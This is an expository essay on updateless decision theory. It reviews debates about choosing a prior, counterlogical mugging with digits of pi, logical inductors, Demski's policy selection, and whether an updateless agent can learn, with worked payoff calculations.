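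But Wyeth conceded that the agent might start rewriting itself as soon as someone switches it on, when it knows almost nothing, and so end up with many of UDT's problems. He replied that letting a new agent modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory, unless someone can undo the changes and restart it. He hoped that by the time it "grows up" it would make only sensible changes. That hope depends on how the agent is brought up, and UDT's defenders could hope the same for an agent whose designers wait until it is well informed before they fix its prior.

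### A simplicity prior

Solomonoff's prior weights possible worlds by their simplicity, not by what any particular agent happened to believe. It treats each world as a program for a fixed universal computer, the reference machine, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

But the weights depend on the machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator of fixed length, so the weights that two machines give to the same world differ by at most a constant factor. An updateful agent can usually expect evidence to outweigh that factor. For an updateless agent, a small factor can change whether it pays Omega. Suppose only two programs matter, one for the heads world and one for the tails world. On a machine where they are equally long, *p* = 1/2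 and the agent pays. If the heads program is six bits longer on another machine, heads has 1/64 of the weight of tails, so *p* = 1/65 and the agent still pays. If it is seven bits longer, *p* = 1/129 and the agent refuses.

Vanessa Kosoy, who has developed her own mathematical theory of agents, thinks that this kind of arbitrariness is unavoidable. She and Dai discussed it under his post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). In her view there is no uniquely correct prior, just as there is no uniquely correct universal machine. At most there is a correct family of priors, in which any two members μ and ν satisfy

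μ ≤ *C*ν and ν ≤ *C*μ

for some constant *C*. Agents with prior X are likely to evolve and flourish in universes drawn from X, and agents with prior Y in universes drawn from Y, so neither prior is better everywhere.

Kosoy also used the game of chicken to argue that it is not a defect in a theory if its results depend on the agent's prior. Suppose an ideal theory settled how to play every game. Two drivers who followed it would have to play symmetrically, perhaps by flipping a shared coin to decide who swerves. But any sane driver would swerve against a rock that always goes straight, so the rock does better against an ideal driver than another ideal driver would.

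Dai said that he would find "it's subjective/arbitrary" a pretty unsatisfying answer. Kosoy's family of priors doesn't determine what to tell Omega, because it includes both the prior that gives heads a probability of 1/65 and the one that gives it 1/129. Her argument about the rock shows that no strategy wins against every opponent, but it doesn't settle which prior to build into an agent.

The Solomonoff prior may also be too broad. An updateless agent that uses it will make sacrifices for worlds that its designers don't believe in. One could defend those sacrifices by holding that every computable world really exists, in proportion to its weight. Demski suspects that people slide into this belief from a useful method of prediction without noticing. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse. He also expects that, in our universe, agents that care only about this universe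 will outcompete agents that divide their concern among all universes.

### Omega's beliefs

Suppose Omega tells you that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would give it $1 otherwise. You know that the second prime is 3. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggested asking how Omega came to pick this statement and working out the odds from there, rather than returning to an artificial state of ignorance about primes.

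Another participant took this to mean using Omega's own state of ignorance as the prior, and asked what could justify that. You would then pay every time, even when the deal is bad. Suppose Omega asks you for $10 in the real world so that you get $1 million in some other world. By the earlier calculation, this is a good deal if your prior gave the other world more than one chance in 100,001. If you thought it far less likely than that, it is unclear why you should care that Omega thought it likely.

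The objector then reconsidered, because Omega might predict you by imagining a copy of you whose mind it has edited to share Omega's odds. You would want that copy to pay, since its payment earns you the million, and the copy would want the same of you. Paying then resembles cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, the objector wrote, you should refuse if your prior made it likely that Omega would ask you for money and unlikely that it would ever give you any.

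The first participant gave up the idea of paying on the second prime, but pointed out that Omega's methods still matter. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and makes offers only on those, you should refuse even when you can't tell whether a given one is false. The objector added that if Omega is equally likely to pick true and false statements, it might be worth paying even on an obvious contradiction, as part of a policy that does well on average. In each case you use your own prior to estimate how Omega chooses its statements. Omega's beliefs matter as one more thing you are uncertain about, but they can't replace that prior.

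### The designer's prior

Demski poses the question as a thought experiment in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. Suppose we have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a working UDT agent to maximize it, but we still have to choose the agent's prior. Demski debates an imaginary Bayesian, who recommends using exactly our own prior. If the agent's prior were broader than ours, the agent would sacrifice things we value for the sake of worlds we don't believe in. If the prior already included too much knowledge, the agent might refuse gambles that we would endorse.

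But we don't know exactly what our own prior is. The Bayesian suggests letting the machine study humans and estimate it. Suppose we have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and the machine will be able to tell which is ours, though we can't. Suppose also that P₂ is so bad that even if the machine ran UDT with an even split between the two, it would cause a catastrophe, as judged by P₁. The Bayesian admits that the machine should find out which prior is ours and then drop the other one. Demski answers that this is the new decision theory he has in mind. Like the machine, we are still working out which prior to use, so we shouldn't simply follow UDT with our current best guess either.

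A reader objected that ordinary UDT already handles this kind of case. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs you $10,000, and you can find out which is which by running a long computation. A UDT agent will run the computation and open the right envelope if it has enough time, and will leave both closed if it doesn't. It doesn't need to revise its prior, because "Act on the result of the computation" is itself a policy.

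Demski replied with an example in which a machine gives equal chances to two hypotheses, that humans value puppies and that humans value rainbows, and can find out which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to value, which is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, so the reader is right about this version.

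Demski then changed the hypotheses into what he called "nosy neighbors". Under the nosy version of the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are valuable everywhere, including in the possible universe where humans value puppies, and the nosy puppy hypothesis does the same for puppies. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
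| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

The machine learns that humans want puppies and makes rainbows anyway. Demski thinks the same thing can happen when the machine is learning which prior is correct.

The reader couldn't see how a nosy hypothesis makes sense, because it seemed like claiming that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski replied that such hypotheses are mathematically fine, because one possible world can contain facts that depend on what happens in another, such as the results of an accurate simulation. He added that his argument would hold even if they were nonsense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

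The objection is therefore narrower than the story of P₁ and P₂ suggests, since UDT goes wrong only when the values that hold under one hypothesis also apply to worlds where another is true. But such nosy values don't seem unusual for an updateless person, who already cares about worlds other than the actual one. If she thinks suffering is bad, she will probably think it bad even in worlds where people turned out not to mind it.

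*Geometric UDT*, Demski's more concrete 2025 proposal, treats the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses. Each hypothesis's fallback is what it would get if the agent simply updated, and the agent picks the policy with the largest product of gains over these fallbacks. In the nosy example, updating gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would give the puppy hypothesis nothing, so the bargain excludes that policy and the machine makes what humans want.

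Someone still has to decide how to divide the prior into hypotheses. *Coherent Care* describes the two extremes in a related scheme of Demski's. Treating all possible worlds as a single hypothesis gives ordinary UDT, and dividing them finely enough gives an agent that updates on everything. This division therefore determines much of what the choice of prior determined before.

A machine that learns our prior also needs a prior of its own to start with, as Kosoy noted in her exchange with Dai. She would base it on a simple measure of complexity, such as the length of an expression in a basic programming language, and she expects that any reasonable measure would lead to similar results. This seems plausible if the machine updates while it studies us. If it is updateless from the start, its starting weights could still matter after it has fully learned our prior, for the reason shown in the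 nosy example.

### Whether one prior can be correct

A strict subjectivist would say that the question has no answer beyond the agent's own beliefs. Demski's imaginary Bayesian argues that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality that it can give. The Bayesian grants Demski's point that Alice can think Bob's beliefs more accurate than her own, but says that this gives her no reason to change her prior. If she trusts Bob, her probabilities already satisfy

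P(*X* | Bob's probabilities are *q*) = *q*(*X*).

If she learns that Bob gives rain an 80% chance, she gives it 80% too. Bob's opinions are just more information, and her policy can specify what to do with it.

Demski answers that Alice may not have the mental capacity for this. To plan for everything Bob might believe, she has to represent all his possible states of belief, and he may know as much as she does or more. The same goes for her own later beliefs. The Bayesian takes this to mean that updating is a less demanding substitute for UDT, for agents with limited computing power. Demski isn't satisfied with that conclusion, because UDT would still be the ideal that such agents were approximating. He introduces P₁ and P₂ at this point to show that the difficulty isn't only one of computing power.

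He also came to think that "our own prior" was the wrong description of what the machine should look for, because we are trying to find out which beliefs we endorse, and that is a normative question. He called the answer "subjectively objective" and compared it to Yudkowsky's view of morality. Accuracy, the usual standard for beliefs, doesn't help here, because once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate probability of heads is zero, and an agent that uses it will refuse to pay. Anyone who wants the agent to use 1/2 needs some other sense in which 1/2 is correct. Demski tentatively suggested calling a toss fair if it belongs naturally to a series of tosses that come out about half heads and contain no pattern the agent could exploit. It isn't obvious how to extend this to events that happen only once.

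One commenter disagreed with Demski, arguing that our choice of prior is bound to be partly arbitrary and that we can't know in advance which changes to it are safe. For example, a predictor might punish exactly the agents that revise their prior after deciding which beliefs they endorse. To get clean theoretical results, Demski was comfortable assuming that no predictor does this, as long as the theory still behaves somewhat sanely if one does.

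An agent that changes its prior also loses some consistency, but the loss can be small. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2012) studied decision-makers who drop their model when it fails a test and start again with a new one. This violates Bayes' rule, so a bettor can offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Weinstein showed that this certain loss is small if they rarely change models. His decision-makers update between changes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to UDT, but it counts against the idea that any departure from a fixed prior is ruinous.

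Unlike Demski and the imaginary Bayesian, Dai wasn't sure that the prior is subjective. He thought that working out the nature of our priors, and what they should contain if there is a right answer, was part of the general project of philosophy and didn't have much to do with learning. Demski agreed that the question was closely related to philosophy. The proposal he was defending came from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023). According to a comment under his essay, the original idea covered revisions that come from reflecting on how to set priors as well as those prompted by new possibilities. That would allow for an objective prior if there turned out to be one.

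If Dai is right, UDT could be the correct theory but still lack the right prior. A machine deployed before philosophers find that prior will still have to act on some prior, and under strict updatelessness it won't replace it when they find the right one.

### Dai's open problems and selfish values

By 2023, Dai himself was "really not sure" that UDT was on the right track. He suggested that its real lesson was that decision theory is much more puzzling than anyone had realized, and he listed seven open problems, most of them wide open as far as he knew. They included how an agent should define what would follow from a choice it doesn't make, how humans, who can't read their own source code, can tell whose decisions are correlated with theirs, and how an agent can be updateless about mathematics when other agents may be racing to commit themselves first. Dai also thought that game theory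 is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for causal ones.

Another problem on the list undercuts the argument that agents would turn themselves into UDT agents if they could. Suppose a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few causal reasoners among them, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. The UDT agents cooperate, because their partners probably reason as they do. The causal reasoners defect and get higher payoffs, so they have no wish to become UDT agents. Dai thought this removed a major argument for UDT.

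He put indexical values at the top of his list. These are values that refer to the person who holds them, such as wanting to get $10,000 yourself rather than just wanting someone to get it. Such values change when an agent learns who it is, as in Christiano's example of the two copies in different cities. Dai noted that UDT "solves" this problem by assuming it away. The utility function in McAllister's formulas takes a complete account of how the world-programs run and returns a number. That account includes two copies as two people, without marking either as "me".

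Humans do seem to care about themselves in particular, so UDT can't fully represent what they want. A selfish agent would need both a prior over worlds and a weight for each person it might turn out to be. Philosophers have rival theories about how to reason from the fact that you are one observer and not another, and Dai had suggested that under UDT these theories become different preferences about whom to care about. By 2023 he doubted that this solved anything, because someone would still have to show which preferences are right, or that there is no fact of the matter. He remarked that "we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems".

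One reader proposed that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should serve the original's interests. If the original no longer exists, the agent would serve the successor the original would have named. Another reader doubted that there is always a well-defined original.

Kosoy thought it irrational for an agent not to care about its copies. She compared this to the impatience of someone who would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were a year away. That person's earlier and later selves disagree, and a rational agent should be able to settle the disagreement by negotiating with itself. The comparison won't persuade Christiano, because he doesn't think an agent whose values have changed is making a mistake.

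## Being updateless about mathematics

Choosing a prior is already hard when Omega's offer depends on a coin toss, but the agent can learn how the coin landed only by observation. It can spend years working out how to respond and still give heads a probability of one half. If the offer depends on a mathematical fact instead, the agent may work out that fact while evaluating the offer.

Counterlogical mugging replaces the coin in Nesov's game with such a fact. Suppose Omega uses a very distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would hand over $100 if the digit were 0. The digit is 0, and Omega asks for the $100. Before working out the digit, a sensible agent gives each value a probability of 1/2, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as in the coin game. An agent that hears about the game at that stage and can edit its code has as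 much reason to make itself pay as it had with the coin.

But the digit was always 0. Nothing the player knew before the toss excluded heads, whereas a digit of 1 contradicts the definition of pi. An ideal reasoner who knows all of mathematics gives the true digit a probability of 1 from the start. By its prior, paying only loses $100, so it refuses even if it follows UDT. The puzzle therefore arises only for agents that work things out over time, which must use some early stage of their own thinking as the prior. In a comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), jessicata described a logically updateless agent. When doing so is beneficial, the agent commits to a policy early enough in "logical time" (roughly the order in which reasoners compute facts) that even a predictor with little computing power can know about the commitment.

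### How much to forget

An agent that forgets too little still knows the digit and refuses to pay. One that forgets too much no longer understands Omega's offer and will, as Demski put it in the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, "do some random thing".

In Demski's prime-number example, the best policy depends on how much mathematical knowledge the agent uses when choosing it. Suppose Omega pays an agent $10,000 if a certain 1,000-digit number is prime, provided that the agent would pay $100 if it isn't. As with the coin, paying is the better policy if the chance of winning is above 1 in 101. An agent that knows nothing about primes might put the chance at 1/2 and pay. One that knows how rare primes of that size are puts it at about 1 in 2,300 and refuses. If it then divides the number by every prime below a million and finds no factor, the chance rises to about 1 in 94, and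 paying is the better policy again. If a standard test then shows that the number isn't prime, the chance falls to zero.

The agent's answer changes three times as it learns more. It can't find the right amount of ignorance by deciding to stop thinking just before its answer changes, because it has no reason to stop before the first change rather than the third.

### Short, medium and long proofs

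One commenter in that discussion proposed a model based on searching for proofs. The agent can search only short proofs. The predictor can search medium-length proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely, and a short proof shows that they are long enough. Determining how the coin landed takes a long proof.

The coin is called "true" if it is the kind on which Omega asks for money. The agent loses $100 if the coin is true and the agent pays. It gains $10,000 if the coin is false and there is a medium proof of the statement "If the coin is true, the agent pays." Otherwise it gets nothing.

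To decide, the agent goes through all the short proofs of statements of the form "If I do *X*, I get *Y* if the coin is true and *Z* if the coin is false." It then does the *X* with the highest value of *Y* + *Z*, which amounts to treating the coin as fair. For paying, it finds a total of

−$100 + $10,000 = $9,900,

because medium proofs are enough to show that it pays. Refusing could beat this only if it brought the full $10,000 on a false coin. According to the commenter, that would require a medium proof of "If the coin is true, the agent pays." But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Put together, the two proofs show that the coin is false, and they do so in medium length. That contradicts the assumption that the coin takes a long proof to settle, so the agent never finds a better total for refusing, and it pays.

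The commenter immediately pointed out a "huge problem" with this apparent victory for updatelessness. The agent doesn't know that the coin is hard, although whoever writes down the model does. The agent therefore can't rule out a medium-length proof that the coin is false. Such a proof would also establish "If the coin is true, the agent pays", because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The predictor would then reward every agent, including those that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short proofs alone. So the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. The commenter thought this was the main difficulty with mathematical coins in general, since an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin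 is hard, and so can never exclude the possibility that a slightly longer proof would settle it.

Demski asked why the difficulty should remain for an agent that uses probabilities. A logical inductor might guess that a coin is hard, either from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers make about which problems are hard. If it can't guess this, it is right to give some probability to the predictor's working out the coin. With Nesov's stakes, that probability would have to be very high to change the decision. Let *q* be the chance that the predictor can settle a false coin, and so rewards everyone. Paying then improves the agent's winnings on a false coin only in the remaining cases, and it is still the better policy if

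0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $10,000 > 0.5 × $100,

which holds whenever *q* is below 99%. The agent doesn't need a proof that the coin is hard. It only needs to think that there is more than a 1% chance of it.

The commenter accepted that Demski might be right and concluded that updatelessness would then be easy to program. The agent could spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run it. If the agent expected a bet on a mathematical fact, it would choose a program that computes the fact, and if it expected a mugging, it would choose one that pays. Demski replied with his usual worry that an inductor's early beliefs can be very poor.

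### An inductor that already knows the digit

The opposite danger is that the agent never has a suitable state of ignorance. One early design used a universal inductor, which *Universal Inductors* defines as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. It behaves like a logical inductor that has been given no theorems. Since it starts without axioms, it might seem ignorant enough about arithmetic to serve as an updateless prior.

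*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why universal inductors don't provide updatelessness about mathematics. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory its bits describe, but that is different from being uncertain about what a computation will output. A short program can print the digits of pi forever. A string that matches pi for a very long time and then differs usually takes a longer program, which must also specify where the change occurs. A powerful inductor that has seen enough digits of pi will therefore predict more of them, even if it hasn't connected the string with circles or arithmetic.

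In an argument from *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), Omega plays for smaller stakes, paying $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1 and asking for $1 if it is 0. The agent chooses its policy using the beliefs that a universal inductor reaches in the limit, after seeing a long initial run of pi's digits, so it is already nearly certain of the distant digit.

If the digit is 1, the agent is nearly certain that Omega will never ask it for money. It expects a policy of paying when asked to cost almost nothing and to be worth about $2, so it adopts that policy. If the digit is 0, it expects the same policy to lose about $1, so it refuses. The agent does better than it would by paying every time, because it collects the prize whenever there is one and never gives up money for the sake of a world that can't exist.

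A commenter objected that the example misses the point of counterlogical mugging, which concerns questions the agent can't answer in advance. No inductor can predict a digit too distant for it to compute. This seems right for any agent still partway through its calculations, and no agent ever reaches the limit. But a real agent will sometimes already know the digit when Omega arrives. Whether it can then get the $2 by bluffing depends on what Omega imagines when it supposes that the digit is 0.

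### Supposing that a digit is different

The bluff seems bound to fail. If the digit were 0, the agent's calculation would also have come out as 0, so in Omega's imagined world the agent would believe that the digit is 0 and refuse. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that nobody can make this supposition precise.

Its simplest illustration is an algorithm that uses the singular-value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. It makes no sense to ask what the algorithm would output if matrices had no such decomposition, because changing the basic properties of matrices would change too much else.

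Changing a digit of pi in isolation is harder than it seems, because the inductor contains traders running every reasonably fast computation, and many of these compute pi. Some use well-known methods, and others use methods nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, so an outsider can't tell what they are computing. Some estimate the digits by random sampling, and others constantly check their own work and report an error if anyone has changed a bit. A group could arrange for the price of some obscure sentence to encode digits of pi, and another trader could read the digits off the price. To change one digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, then everything connected with that, until it had altered all of mathematics.

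Omega could instead change only the most obvious calculations of pi. *Doubts about Updatelessness* objects to this by comparing two inductors. In inductor A, most of the influential traders compute pi in disguised ways that Omega's changes miss. In inductor B, the changes affect most of the influential traders. The true digit is 1, so Omega has to imagine each agent facing a digit of 0. The imagined A still believes the digit is 1, so it keeps to its policy and pays. The imagined B comes to believe the digit is 0, so it refuses. A therefore gets the prize and B doesn't, although the two may act alike in every real situation. Omega is rewarding them for how they think rather than what they do, which makes the problem unfair by the standard that tiling theorems use.

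On this view, Omega is tampering with the agent's prior. Similarly, someone might simulate how you would behave if you were convinced that the moon was about to crash into the Earth, and then treat you accordingly. You probably can't control what that version of you does, and if it did something you regretted, nobody would blame your decision theory.

An agent that knows how Omega will tamper can respond by rewriting itself to pay exactly when its own probabilities show signs of Omega's changes. This works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. If Omega starts its simulation earlier, the simulated agent may see a digit of 0 before the game begins and rewrite itself to refuse, in which case the real agent gets nothing.

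Demski became more hopeful about this part of the problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he said that for about a year he had considered the problem of counterfactuals mostly settled, as long as some of the mathematics worked out. He thought the research directions he proposed there had a high chance of basically solving it, for mathematical facts as well as others.

### A predictor that doesn't know the digit

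A better answer to the charge of unfairness is that Omega doesn't have to imagine false mathematics. A commenter on *Doubts about Updatelessness* described a game in which nobody, including Omega, has enough computing power at first to learn anything about whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. Later, everybody can compute it.

Before Omega knows the digit, it assigns a probability *p* to the agent's paying $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd. Everyone then becomes able to compute the digit. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability *p*. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

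Suppose Omega understands the agent well. An agent that will pay has a *p* close to 1 and can expect, by the odds that everyone gave at the start,

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50.

An agent that will refuse has a *p* close to 0 and can expect to gain nothing. But once the digit turns out to be odd, paying only loses the agent a dollar, so an agent that acts on its latest beliefs refuses. The problem has the same structure as the original mugging, and Omega has not altered anyone's calculations. Omega might be an ordinary causal reasoner who profits from making accurate predictions.

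The game shows that *Doubts about Updatelessness* goes too far in treating counterlogical mugging as an unfair problem. The paper's argument applies to an Omega that already knows the digit and has to pretend not to. Predictors who form their predictions before they know the relevant facts seem much more likely in practice, because anyone who forms an opinion of you today does so without knowing how the mathematics you do tomorrow will turn out.

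On the usual account of updatelessness, the agent cares about impossible worlds in proportion to the weight it once gave them. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this picture awkward, partly because the weights change with the policy the agent is considering: it has to give zero weight to every world in which it picks a different one. The post suggests thinking of such problems as attempts to control the computation that the predictor is running. This fits the game with the odd digit well, because being the kind of agent that pays raises *p*, which is a quantity in the real world, and that gives the agent a reason to be that kind of agent.

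### What the agent may work out first

If the predictor's reasoning is what matters, the agent needs to forget only what would interfere with that reasoning. *Doubts about Updatelessness* makes this point with the extra bit that matches Omega's own bit 75% of the time. Looking at the extra bit first was the better plan because Omega left it unchanged when imagining the other outcome.

Suppose instead that Omega always imagines the extra bit as 0 when it asks itself whether you would pay. An agent that looks and updates does badly. If it sees a 1, its decision has no effect on Omega's prediction, so paying could only cost it money. If it sees a 0, the chance of winning has fallen to 25%, and paying looks worth

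0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25.

It refuses either way and earns nothing. An agent that settles its policy before looking can decide to pay only when the extra bit is 0. Omega will then always expect it to pay, and it earns

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × 0.75 × $1 = $0.625.

So the same piece of information can be safe to update on with one predictor and harmful with another. The post's general result, that an agent loses nothing by first learning whatever Omega holds fixed, uses classical probability and therefore doesn't strictly apply to a logical inductor. If a similar result holds for logical inductors, it suggests a partial answer to Demski's question about primes. Before choosing a policy, you can safely work out any facts about the number that Omega had worked out when it made its prediction, because Omega's expectations already take them into account. For example, if Omega had checked for factors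 below a million, you can safely check for them too.

This gives a separate dividing line for each predictor. The agent would have to find out how much a particular predictor had computed, and it may already have computed more than the predictor by the time they meet. In that case, it must act on odds it no longer believes, and something in its design has to make it do so.

### Policy selection

Demski's policy selection was an attempt to build this into the design. The agent runs a logical inductor for *n* steps, giving the beliefs P*ₙ*. But it chooses its policy using the beliefs from a much earlier step, *f*(*n*). In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he suggests the logarithm of *n* as one possibility. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that thinks for a million steps chooses its policy after about 20. In simplified form, it picks the policy π that maximizes

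E*_f_*₍*ₙ*₎(*U* | the agent's policy is π),

where the subscript shows that the expectation uses the early beliefs. The agent then applies π to P*ₙ* to get its action, so nothing it has learned goes to waste.

In counterlogical mugging, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the inductor to compute by step *f*(*n*). It also gets the million in Agent Simulates Predictor if it chooses its policy early enough for the weak predictor to follow the choice. In another of Demski's cases, someone builds an agent to plant flowers, examines its code, and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. To get that better outcome, it has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If its programmers have given it sensory data or axioms about itself from the start, no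 choice of *f* will make it ignorant enough.

Slowing the growth of *f* lets the agent pay on easier mathematical questions, but the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off, because an agent that treats easy facts as open has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously. He had no rule for choosing *f*, and called the method a "dirty trick" that provides no insight. In his view, an agent can look at a decision problem from many levels of processing power, and each level gives a different picture of what would follow from each choice, with some pictures more useful than others but none the correct one.

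Demski was also unsure whether policy selection is reflectively consistent. He thought someone could probably prove a limited result, because the chosen policy could often imitate a better one instead of replacing itself. But the agent chooses its policy only once, using its early beliefs. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use, and didn't expect policy selection to provide one.

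Stuart Armstrong, replying to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognize a mugging. He also didn't think that information always divides neatly into things to ignore and things to act on. An agent usually wants to respond to a fact in one way and not in another, and a policy can specify how.

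Richard Ngo suggested choosing *f* by having the agent use still earlier beliefs, those at step *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how to choose the policy using its beliefs at step *f*(*n*). Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, agreed that extra layers can help in particular cases, and had tried some himself. Each layer gives the agent another chance to avoid acting on a fact that it would do better to ignore. But the agent's beliefs at the first layer are then even worse, its decisions there are sillier, and it is still unclear how fast *f* should grow. Soto argued that no general solution is possible. The agent's early beliefs are chaotic because it hasn't updated on enough, and its later beliefs are unsuitable because it has updated on too much. To stop in the right place, it would already have to know which information it wants to use. It could know that only if it had thought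 for a long time, and so updated on everything, or if it had started with a lucky prior.

In a less formal reply to Ngo, Demski said he would prefer to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an AI should be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless could hand control of itself to beings that we don't think exist, while one that isn't updateless enough could lose the benefits of cooperating with distant agents that reason as it does. Soto agreed that the problem requires looking at the human prior and our actual circumstances instead of searching for a theorem.

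### A selector that learns slowly

Soto also thought that policy selection describes real agents better than complete updatelessness does. He pictured a small agent, which thinks only briefly, recommending policies to a large one. A UDT agent's prior never changes, but the small agent keeps learning, much more slowly than the large one. If the small agent favors paying Omega, the large agent will pay for a very long time, though the small agent may eventually change its mind.

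Demski's logarithm gives an idea of how long this could take. Suppose the inductor can compute some digit by step 30. An agent that chooses its policy using its beliefs from step log₂ *n* will keep paying on that digit until *n* reaches 2³⁰, or about a billion. From then on, those earlier beliefs include the answer, so the agent refuses to pay.

The drawback is that the agent no longer passes the test of reflective consistency. Soto accepted that an agent that maximizes expected value by its current beliefs must fix a prior and keep it forever to be sure of never wanting a different successor. He didn't expect real agents to do so. People rely on rules of thumb, and it isn't clear what it would mean for someone's present state of mind to settle everything they will ever do. He compared it to planning a move in a board game and then finding out that the rules don't allow it. He thought any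 problem that slow learning can't solve has no solution in principle, because an agent can't both use a piece of information and have the strategic benefits of not using it.

One reader thought this overstated the conflict. An agent in Agent Simulates Predictor may know what the predictor will do, as long as it doesn't use that knowledge to choose its policy. It can then apply the policy to what it knows. The agent delays updating to keep its reasoning simple enough for weaker agents to follow, which lets them coordinate with it. In problems of this kind the agent loses very little by waiting, but it still has to know how weak the other agents are.

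### Updating on computations but not observations

A simpler repair is to make the agent updateless about what it observes but not about mathematics. A reader of one of Soto's essays proposed this as the natural limit for updatelessness. The agent would pay Omega when a coin lands tails, but it would refuse in counterlogical mugging because it would act on any mathematics it had worked out. The reader thought that such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and that it could still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in real life. It would do badly in a world full of counterlogical muggings, but the reader saw no reason to expect such a world. If these muggings did become common, the agent could bind itself in another way, such as by building another agent.

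The first advantage is doubtful. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that updates on its own simulation would have done better not to run it. An agent that follows the reader's rule therefore gives up the gains that have no downside along with the more debatable ones.

Soto made two objections of his own. One was that no sharp line separates computations from observations, an idea he traced to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that our beliefs form a single web, and that we can't sort them into those that are true by meaning alone and those that depend on experience. The reader wasn't convinced, because an agent with a prior over universes and a channel for observations can count whatever comes through the channel as an observation and whatever it calculates internally as a computation. Another participant added that an agent with unlimited computing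 power could work out any digit of pi, but not how a coin had landed.

The reader's definition is clear enough to program, but it can give strange results. Suppose an agent reads a digit of pi off a pocket calculator. The digit came through the observation channel, so the agent sets it aside and pays Omega. If it had done the same calculation in its head, it would have refused. A calculator wired into the agent could count either way. Soto himself wasn't sure that this ambiguity would matter in practice, and was willing to assume that all the powerful agents we care about would draw the line between observing and calculating in the same place.

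His more serious objection was that other agents may not follow the same rule. If he were very sure that everyone else would act on whatever they had worked out, he would do so too. All superintelligent agents might conceivably converge on this, but he didn't think it very likely. They may start from different priors and commit to actions before further thought has brought their beliefs together. An agent that always responds to what it has worked out about the others would then be at a disadvantage against one that had refused to do so.

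The reader didn't see why it should matter if some agents were updateless about logic, and asked for a realistic example of bargaining in which being so would help. Soto also doubted that the agent could rely on binding itself when it needed to. It would have to choose its commitments before it had thought much, so it might choose bad ones. The reader agreed that self-binding was no solution, and was prepared to lose some value in such cases rather than build an agent that ignores its own mathematics.

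## Whether an updateless agent can learn

Soto's slow learner pays Omega for a very long time and may then stop. A UDT agent with a fixed prior never stops, because nothing it observes changes the odds it acts on. Demski's main complaint in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* is that this can prevent the agent from learning at all. A real agent first has to learn that it is in a counterfactual mugging, and UDT, which people say "solves" the problem, doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on what it learns.

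### The same coin every week

Demski starts with a counterfactual mugging that repeats forever. Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and you pay the $100 Omega asks for. A week later Omega asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and tells you it will return every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 each week, as long as you would have paid on tails that week. You can afford the $100, though it hurts.

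Demski assumes that every dollar is worth the same to you and that you discount future money, which keeps the totals finite. Suppose money loses 0.1% of its value to you with each week that you have to wait for it. An endless series of weekly payments is then worth 1,000 times as much as one payment, and before the toss the policy of always paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $4,950,000.

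This is 1,000 times the value of paying once, so an agent that pays in the first week should pay every week. The value of paying in only some weeks is between that of paying every week and that of never paying.

After a hundred weeks, you have given Omega $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by then. If you would still pay happily, he asks you to imagine that Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

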